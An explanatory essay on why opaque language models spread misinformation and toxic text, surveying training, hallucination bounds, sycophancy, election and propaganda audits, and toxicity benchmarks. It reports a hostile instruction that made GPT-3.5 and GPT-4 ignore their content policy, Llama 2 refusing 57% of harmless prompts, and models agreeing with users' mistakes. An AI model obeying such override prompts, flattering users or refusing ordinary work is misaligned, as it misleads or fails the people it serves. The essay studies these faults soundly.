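# Misinformation and toxicity in opaque language models, and the technical checks proposed against them

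## The claim that opaque models are hard to trust

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, translate, write and program. The models also produce false statements and sometimes abusive language. Many researchers hold that both faults are hard to control because the models are opaque, meaning that people cannot tell why a model gives a particular output. If they are right, people cannot decide whether to believe a model by inspecting it, and those who rely on it have to test its output.

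### How developers make a language model

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and some of the harmful material. Then comes pre-training. The network takes in a text one word at a time, as Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, describes it, and gives each possible next word a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the network slightly, so that the word that actually came next will get a higher probability in similar contexts. In symbols, training pushes up the sum

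$$\log p(w_1) + \log p(w_2 \mid w_1) + \log p(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \dots$$

where $p(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2)$ is the probability of the third word given the first two. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The algorithm changes the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another, until the figure is a little above 0.6. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the sentence is true.

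Training a model on billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model, which does little but continue text. Given an instruction, it may simply carry on writing the instruction. Post-training trains it to answer instead. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they make some outputs more likely and others less likely, based on people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, on whether the answer passes an automatic test. The number of stages has grown. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes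 three stages of base training (pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts), followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that sells a chatbot then usually adds other software around the model, such as web search or a filter for harmful text.

The software usually draws each word of an answer at random, according to the model's probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and several of the proposed checks use this variation.

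A programmer writes the instructions in ordinary software, so someone with enough patience can trace a wrong figure on a tax form to a line of code. But no line of code contains a language model's answer to a question about France. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) describes the behaviour of such models as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Developers choose the data, the network's design and the rewards, and often learn afterwards how these shape the model's behaviour. Researchers seem to have discovered only after training OpenAI's GPT-3 that it could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. Several months after the model had gone into wide use, they found that it does better on hard problems when it writes out its reasoning.

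### Where the claim comes from

Krishna (2023) writes in *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* that language models' complexity and lack of transparency have raised concerns about trust, including the spread of misinformation and toxicity.

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim that reaches a reader, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. For example, a model passes on misinformation when it repeats to a student the myth, found on many web pages, that people use only ten per cent of their brains. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model makes up, such as a reference to a nonexistent journal article with a credible title and author. Hallucinations become misinformation once they reach a reader, but much misinformation, like the ten per cent myth, is not hallucinated. Toxicity is rude, hateful or threatening language, and researchers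 usually measure it with a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1. "Thank you for asking" should score near 0 and "Shut up, you worthless idiot" near 1.

Krishna attributes wrong or biased answers to wrong or biased training data. Because nobody can see how the model reaches a decision, people have trouble finding and correcting the fault, so in this account opacity hinders the repair but doesn't cause the false answer. Krishna takes this reasoning from earlier surveys as a starting point and doesn't test it, testing instead whether a model can improve its own answers.

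Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors at Stanford had already raised this worry in 2021, when they coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people then adapt to many uses. By then almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a few such models, and Google's search engine was already using one of them, BERT. Adapted models inherit the flaws of the model underneath. Bommasani and colleagues were troubled that everyone was building on the same few models while nobody clearly understood how these worked or when they failed.

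In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. For toxicity, they took 1,200 opening phrases known to draw toxic continuations and 1,200 harmless ones, and had each model continue every phrase 25 times. They then counted the phrases for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier. They ran the test once with an ordinary instruction ("You are a helpful assistant") and once with a hostile one that told the model to ignore OpenAI's content policy and prefer rude language.

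| Model and instruction | Toxic phrases | Harmless phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci), before this kind of post-training | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary instruction | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, ordinary instruction | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5, hostile instruction | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4, hostile instruction | 100% | 100% |

These are worst-of-25 figures for models from March 2023, so they overstate how often users would have met toxic text, and they don't show how current models behave. Truthfulness was not one of the eight headings and came up only incidentally, for instance in questions about events after the models' training, where the right response was to admit not knowing.

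*TrustLLM* (2024) reviewed 600 papers and identified eight dimensions of trust: truthfulness, safety (including toxicity), fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It scored 16 models on more than 30 datasets, but only for the first six dimensions, because it found transparency and accountability too difficult to benchmark. The benchmark therefore covers harms such as misinformation and toxicity but not transparency, the lack of which is supposed to make those harms intractable. Proprietary models, whose makers keep the weights and much of the method private, generally scored better than models anyone can download, which fits poorly with the claim that opaque models are hard to trust. Meta's downloadable Llama 2 was an exception, but its smallest version also refused 57% of harmless prompts, and refusing so often can easily make a model look safe.

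Both benchmarks are outdated as measurements, but their categories are still used. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sort all 144 papers from six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. No papers were about truthfulness in 2021 and 2022, but 13 or 14 a year were in 2025 and 2026. Gupta and colleagues had to add a category for explainability, which neither benchmark scored. Explainability papers fell from nine in the first two years to two in 2025, then rose to 13 in 2026, when researchers turned to studying the models' internals directly. The counts are small and come from one workshop, although Gupta and colleagues found a similar spread of topics in about 2,000 papers from larger conferences.

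### Three kinds of opacity

"Lack of transparency" covers at least three different conditions, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

One reason opaque models are hard to trust is that people cannot read their internals. Anyone with a model's weights can look at them, but they are just a very long list of numbers. Bowman wrote that the models of early 2023 had hundreds of billions of connections, some used many times while processing a single piece of text, and concluded that any precise explanation of an output would be too complex for a human to understand. No technique then available could lay out what knowledge or reasoning a model was using. Asking the model did not help much either, because its explanation need not match the computation that produced its answer. Interpretability research has advanced since then, so Bowman's conclusion should be read as applying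 to early 2023.

Opaque models are also hard to trust because developers do not disclose their data and methods. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the contents of its training data. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on *DecodingTrust*, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that outsiders did not know everything that went into training such models, and the institute's article gives this as an added motive for the study. Disclosure got worse between 2024 and 2025, at least by the best available measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer might publish. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Training data and computing power were among the topics on which the companies disclosed least.

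The 2025 scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the 2025 edition scored several companies for the first time and raised the bar for several items. The new companies can't explain all of the decline, because Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. It is hard to tell from the totals how much of those drops came from stricter marking and how much from greater secrecy, but Wan and colleagues report cases where a company had published a fact in 2024 and no longer did in 2025.

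The term "open" can mislead here. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their main models but still averaged only 30 points, because publishing a model's weights does not disclose what went into them. A few developers publish both. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes, included OLMo and the Apertus models because their training data are known and, for three of the base models, the developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training.

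The remaining condition is that people cannot predict the behaviour, even when they know a lot about the parts. Developers can forecast a model's average success at next-word prediction from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, but they cannot forecast its particular skills in the same way. On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks, larger models improved gradually on some tasks, improved abruptly on others, and stayed level or got worse on the rest. Bowman likened investing in a bigger model to buying a mystery box. His evidence concerns models that nobody had trained yet, and predicting how a finished model will respond to an unfamiliar question is a somewhat different problem. The range of possible questions makes that prediction hard too, and *TrustLLM* attributes some inaccurate and misleading output to this breadth and complexity.

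OLMo shows that a model can be opaque without being secret. Its developers have published the data and the training stages, but its weights are still billions of numbers, and nobody can list in advance the questions it will get wrong.

### The claim as an argument

With these distinctions in hand, the claim breaks into four steps:

1. Language models produce false and toxic text often enough to matter.
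2. People cannot see what causes a given false or toxic output.
3. People cannot reliably fix a fault whose cause they cannot see.
4. So people have to check a model's outputs before relying on them.

Step 1 is a matter of counting, which does not require seeing inside the model. Wang and colleagues got all their figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by sending text to OpenAI's models over the internet and scoring the responses.

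Whether step 2 is true depends on what kind of opacity is meant. It applies to both OLMo and GPT-4 if the problem is that their weights are unreadable. If the problem is secrecy, the step is weaker for OLMo, because outsiders can at least search its training data for a false sentence. But the data may well contain the correction too, and the search doesn't show why the model produced one rather than the other.

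Most of the disagreement is about step 3, and it depends on how reliable a repair has to be. People often fix things they do not understand, and the table above has an apparent example. Toxic continuations of harmless phrases fell from about 31% with GPT-3 to around 1% or less with its successors. Post-training rewards and penalises outputs, so nobody had to read the weights to achieve this. Someone who accepts the claim can answer that step 3 is about *reliable* repair, and that one hostile instruction raised the figure to nearly 100%.

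Step 4 would hold even if the model were not opaque. Careful readers also check encyclopedias, which are not opaque, because a source can be wrong and an error could have serious consequences. But the step does not show that a check will work. If the checker is the same model or a similar one, its check will be as opaque as the original answer.

### The proposed checks and how to score them

Researchers have proposed three kinds of check that require little more than the model itself. Uncertainty estimation scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that a person or program can withhold doubtful ones. Consistency checks test whether answers agree across repeated samples, wordings, languages, related questions or different models, on the theory that invented answers vary more than known ones. Self-correction prompts the model to find faults in its own answer and revise it. Krishna tried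 this on GPT-3.5, and the gains varied by task.

Calibration is one of two measures of how good an uncertainty estimate is. It measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, it is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident if 60 are right.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

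A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it states 80% confidence for every answer and gets 80% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores give a user no way to pick out the wrong answers. Halving every doubt score would ruin a good calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A user who wants to discard the worst answers needs a good ranking, while one deciding whether to act on a single medical answer needs the percentage to be accurate.

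Both measures assume that answers are right or wrong, which suits falsehood much better than toxicity. A reader needs outside facts to judge a statement false, but can usually recognize an insult from the words alone. A model can also produce an insult without any sign of uncertainty, giving it a high probability and generating it in every sample.

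## How false statements arise and reach users

A false statement in a chatbot's answer can come from at least four sources. The model may have learned it from its training text, made it up because it lacked the fact, accepted it from the user's question, or copied it from a web page it found while answering. A change that reduces errors from one source can increase errors from another. Web search, for example, supplies facts the model lacks, but it also gives propagandists a way to get false claims into the answer.

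### Imitating falsehoods in the training text

Next-word training takes no account of truth. Suppose that 100 training passages bring up people who crack their knuckles, and that 70 of them go on to warn of arthritis, a common belief with little evidence behind it. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the warning, these passages contribute

$$70 \log p + 30 \log (1-p)$$

to the sum that training pushes up. The expression is largest at $p = 0.7$. So a model that predicts this text as well as possible will give the warning in 70% of its answers, and a cruder model that missed the pattern might give it less often.

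Lin, Hilton and Evans tested for this kind of imitation in *TruthfulQA* (2021). They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, on subjects including health, law and politics. When they asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help. The best model they tried, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a human was truthful on 94%.

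Larger models generally did worse, which is better evidence of imitation than low scores alone, because a low score could just mean that the questions were hard. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than smaller ones, as they usually do.

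Lin and colleagues designed the test to draw out GPT-3's errors. They tried their first questions on it and discarded most of those it got right, which left 437, then wrote another 380 of the same kind without trying them first. The 58% therefore reflects GPT-3's weak spots and does not estimate how often it misled people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) later put the base model only slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 on these questions and attributed a large further gain to post-training. Because the questions and answers have been on the public internet since 2021, a high score today could partly reflect memorization of the test.

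Developers can train a model not to repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because many people have written corrections. A slant in most published text in a language is harder to remove. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable, apparently because of state control of Chinese media, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, but it seems to arise in the same way as the arthritis warning.

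### Inventing what the model does not know

A model can produce a falsehood that nobody ever wrote. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang use the example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which builds on a proof in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Together the papers set a lower limit on how often a certain kind of model must make things up.

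Suppose a training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a one in five chance that the rest of the text does not give that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about one in five new birthday statements from the same source will concern a person whose birthday is not in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

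If a birthday is missing from the training text, nothing else in the text lets a model work it out. The model has 365 dates that look about equally likely, and 364 of them are wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in training to estimate the share that are missing altogether. If 20% appear once, about 20% are missing, and a model that names dates as readily as its training text does will get nearly all of those wrong. They therefore expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday facts. A real model's error rate can easily be higher, because it will also fail to retain some of the birthdays that appeared once.

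In the 2025 paper the bound has roughly this form:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \varepsilon_N - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers. For a birthday, $E$ is 364, so $2/E$ is about half a percentage point. The term $\varepsilon_N$ accounts for chance variation in the sample and shrinks as the number of training examples $N$ grows. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the probability the model gives to the answers it favours with the probability of the same answers in the source of the training text. The bound holds with probability at least 99%.

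The bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be too large for the bound to rule that out. Kalai and colleagues accept this and don't claim that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that pre-training keeps $\delta$ small because it pushes a model to match its training text, and so a good base model will guess. Post-training could teach it to abstain, but most of the tests that developers use give no credit for abstaining.

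The other assumptions limit the rule too. It covers arbitrary facts, so it implies nothing about sums or spelling, where a model could learn a pattern. It assumes that questions come in the same mix as the training text, so it overestimates errors for people who mostly ask about celebrities and underestimates them for people who ask about their neighbours. It also assumes that the model answers from memory.

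The 2025 paper has a more general result for errors with other causes. It concerns a test in which a mixture of answers, half valid and half random errors, is sorted by accepting every answer to which the model gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely produced errors would sort the mixture well. A model that sorts it badly, for whatever reason, must therefore also produce errors, at a rate of at least about twice the sorting error, less some correction terms.

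Neither proof refers to the network's internals. A model whose internals people could fully understand would be subject to the same bound if trained in the same way, which counts against blaming opacity for this kind of error. Secrecy matters only for calculating the bound for a particular model, because that requires counting the facts that appear once in the training text.

Outside such proofs, it can be difficult to tell invention from other kinds of error. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, researchers at Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, asked Claude why voters should elect Representative Don Davis of North Carolina. Claude listed "former school superintendent" among his credentials, but that credential belonged to a different person. The model may have invented a plausible detail, or it may have found a real page about the wrong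 man.

### Accepting a false premise

Most written "why" questions are about something that happened, and the text after them explains it. A model trained on such text will tend to give an explanation even if the event never happened. Post-training can strengthen this tendency. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one.

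Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether models reject questions that sound professional but make no sense. An example would be how a company should adjust its depreciation schedule for the colour of its logo. The second version, from early 2026, has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev ran them on more than 70 model configurations and had other language models grade whether each answer clearly rejected the premise, partly challenged it or went along with it. The best of Anthropic's recent models clearly rejected about 90% of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 also did well, but most other models, including OpenAI's and Google's, stayed below about 60%. Newer models were mostly no better than older ones, and letting a model reason for longer did not help. A model that objected to every question would get a perfect score, so these results need to be read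 alongside a model's performance on sensible questions.

Models did much better in tests with familiar falsehoods. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The researchers asked five leading questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, on topics such as rigged voting machines and voting by noncitizens. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and affirmed it in only 4 of 300. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that chatbots also consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories in tests at the Brennan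 Center.

The difference is probably because journalists have often debunked claims about rigged voting machines, while nobody has done so for claims about the depreciation of logos. The results from the ten states fit this explanation. The models did best on specific claims about past election fraud, which news media had covered heavily. On a question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to refute the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to new or very local falsehoods. They also asked each question once, with no follow-up, whereas a user who believes the claim may argue back.

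### Relaying false web pages

When a chatbot searches the web, its software turns the user's question into one or more search queries and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from that text. If that text is false, the answer may well be false too, even if the model has summarised it faithfully.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites run from Moscow. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, and by one count it published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He had not, but the network had published the story,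 and six of the ten repeated it as fact, according to the technology site The Decoder. Blocking the sites did not fully solve the problem. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 but then began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

American campaigners use a version of the same method. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT was asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site that presents itself as local news. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann. A security firm traced 37 such sites, mostly promoting Democrats, and NPR could not find out who ran them. ChatGPT's description of McCann's plan may have been accurate, but its source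 was deceptive, and a fact-check of the answer alone would miss that.

Seeded pages do most harm on topics where little else has been written, which researchers call data voids. In late October 2026 a clip circulated in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's fact-checkers judged the clip likely to be AI-altered. When NewsGuard asked about the claim, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. When AFP asked later, after the debunking had spread, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said in its defence that little reliable information had existed when NewsGuard asked. That seems right, and it means that users are most exposed in the first hours of a false story, when a correction would be most useful.

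The evidence from ordinary election questions is more reassuring. In the answers that de la Fuente and colleagues collected, government sites made up 60% of the citations and civic nonprofits about 25%, and no model favored partisan sources. But answers can also be wrong because the pages behind them are out of date. Asked whether Pennsylvania would tell voters about a mistake on a mail-in ballot, all six models said in at least one language that a wrong or missing date on the envelope could get the ballot rejected, although a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not. On Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, all but Gemini gave five business days, although the law allows five calendar days for 2026.

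De la Fuente and colleagues use the spread between models to guess at the cause of poor answers. No model gave complete and accurate answers to more than 70% of the Arizona questions, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart, so the researchers suspect that current information was hard for any model to find. In Ohio the scores ran from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available and some models handled it badly. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it by changing which pages the models could find.

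### Did search make chatbots less truthful?

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims from the news. It presents each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten products in August 2024 and August 2025, and reports that their rate of false information nearly doubled. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows by subtraction.

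| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard explains the increase as a trade-off, in which chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events now search the web and sometimes repeat false claims they find there. The figures support this only in part. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated the false claim in 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had only started answering the remaining questions, and been wrong equally often, the 2025 figure would have been about 26%. The extra nine points must have some other cause, which could be worse sources, harder claims or chance.

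Chance is a serious possible explanation for the apparent trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-claim rate of 20% for 11 products, one month before the 35% figure. Comparing two months gives weak evidence of a trend when the rate can change by 15 points in one month. Scores for individual products are even less reliable. Those listed by The Decoder, from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, are consistent with 30 prompts per product, which would mean that one answer changes a score by more than three points.

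The table also shows that correct debunks rose from about half to about two thirds. NewsGuard (2025) announced in its press release that the average fail rate had doubled. But the July monitor's definition of failure includes refusals as well as false claims, and by that definition the fail rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got worse over the year depends on how bad it is to leave a user without an answer. For someone checking a rumour, a refusal is a nuisance but a confident confirmation is worse, so NewsGuard's alarm is understandable, even though its headline leaves out the rise in correct debunks.

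Nearly a year later, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary web search, which the earlier audits had not done. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard typed the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three show above their results.

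In about three quarters of cases, the chatbots debunked the false story. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the error. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the false story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which a summary appeared.

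The standard was lenient toward search engines, because they passed if the first page had a single critical link, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it. That makes the chatbots' advantage more convincing. It also makes the summaries' poor results less certain, since a summary has to convey the criticism by itself.

A Google spokesperson objected to the method, telling NPR that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection has some force against the three-quarters figure, because NPR counted an answer as a failure unless it opened with a correct yes or no (or challenged the premise of a leading question), analysed the claim accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. That standard seems fair in one case NPR gives. Asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian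 soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The objection has less force against the comparison with search engines, because that comparison left out such mixed answers. Google is right that the questions were rare, so the result does not measure the share of all answers that are false.

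Chatbots can repeat a false claim even after fact-checkers have debunked it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, questioned several models about the claims it was investigating and listed 39 major errors over five months. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and both Gemini models still did so after Full Fact had published its article on it. Many of the errors concern pictures and videos, where a model has to work out what an image shows before it can look anything up. Ahmed likewise found that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked in total, so its list shows that such errors happen and persist, but not how common they are.

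### Why the rates do not fit on one scale

Besides their leading questions, de la Fuente and colleagues asked 15 plain ones for each state, such as whether a person can vote by mail there. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and the rest left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89% of the time and Muse Spark 61%. In Spanish, the average across models fell to 55%, mostly because of omissions.

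A larger study, released a week before the 2026 midterm elections, covered 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 races (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in the October results, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% had an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said their own comparison with the web version had given similar results.

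| Audit and date of testing | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, some from a would-be spreader | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | False stories spread by states, neutral and leading | Anything short of a clear debunk | about 25% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Leading questions on election controversies (English) | Affirming the claim | 1% |
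| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Ordinary voting questions (English) | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Ordinary voting questions (English) | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| NPR, October 2026 | Ordinary voting questions | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

The figures in the last column come from different kinds of questions, so the drop from 35% to 13.9% in a year does not show that chatbots improved. Adversarial questions are also not always harder. The six models that almost never affirmed a conspiracy theory gave outdated or inaccurate answers to 12% of plain questions about how to vote. Small changes to a plain question can also affect the answer. Utah asks for four identifying digits on a mail ballot but will still count the ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule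 directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature, but only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions on voting by mail explained it.

The definition of failure can change the result even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on an earlier Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections had at least one factual error, while 90% of the same answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, gives "nearly 48-percent error rate" as the headline finding of a *Washington Post* test. According to the same article, the 48% were cases where chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they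 gave a false district in about 11% of all cases. A voter given a false district may study the wrong candidates, while one given no answer still has to look up the district.

It also matters whether the product searched the web, which can vary from answer to answer. The models in the election study had search enabled, but some answers cited nothing, probably because the model had not run a search. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. An average over all answers therefore combines those produced with a search and those produced without one.

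Audit results can also be out of date by the time they are published. An audit of health answers published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 rated about half of them problematic, but it tested five free chatbots in February 2025, using questions meant to push them towards bad advice. The results show what people could get from those products at the time, and developers had replaced the underlying models well before the article appeared.

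The ranking of products also changes with the test. Claude had the lowest false-claim rate in NewsGuard's audit of August 2025, and Anthropic's models led BullshitBench. In the voting study of October 2026, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, the highest rate NPR reports, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. The versions differ, and Anthropic disputes the method. The results may still be compatible, because rejecting a false premise and giving the correct registration deadline for Michigan are different abilities. The two figures that measure nearly the same thing, the rate of outdated or inaccurate answers to ordinary voting questions, are 12% and 13.9%. They come from different products, places and months, so their similarity may be partly chance.

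The number of people who encounter these errors is even less certain. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from late October 2026 in which 8% of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information, while AFP cites another in which two in five Americans had used AI tools to do so. The gap may come from what people count as an AI tool. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots, but 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Those summaries did worse than chatbots in NPR's test, and Google users cannot turn them off.

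## How toxic language arises and how it is measured

Models pick up abusive language much as they pick up popular myths, by learning to predict text that contains it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) measured toxicity in the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and in a public imitation of it, each containing about eight million web pages. The study scored every page with Perspective, the classifier behind the toxicity figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 given earlier, and counted a page as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By that standard, 4.3% of OpenAI's text and 2.1% of the imitation were toxic. OpenAI had tried to keep such material out with a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums, but its text still included at least 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

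A few per cent is enough to cause trouble because a model writes so many answers. Gehman and colleagues had five models write with no prompt at all. For every model, the most toxic of 100 passages could be expected to score above 0.5, and for most models the most toxic of 1,000 scored above 0.9. The differences between models suggested that the training text affected toxicity. GPT-1, which was trained on a collection of books containing a good deal of toxic language, reached high scores after the fewest passages. CTRL, which lets users choose a writing style, scored well below the others when set to write like Wikipedia.

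### Why harmless prompts get abusive continuations

Most people use a model by giving it a prompt, so Gehman and colleagues built a set of 100,000 prompts. They took 25,000 sentences from the public collection for each quarter of Perspective's scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts scored 0.5 or more on their own, and the researchers counted the other 77,000 as harmless. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt.

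They reported two measures. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability, which Wang and colleagues also used, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is two thirds.

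| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, harmless prompts | Probability, toxic prompts | Probability, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
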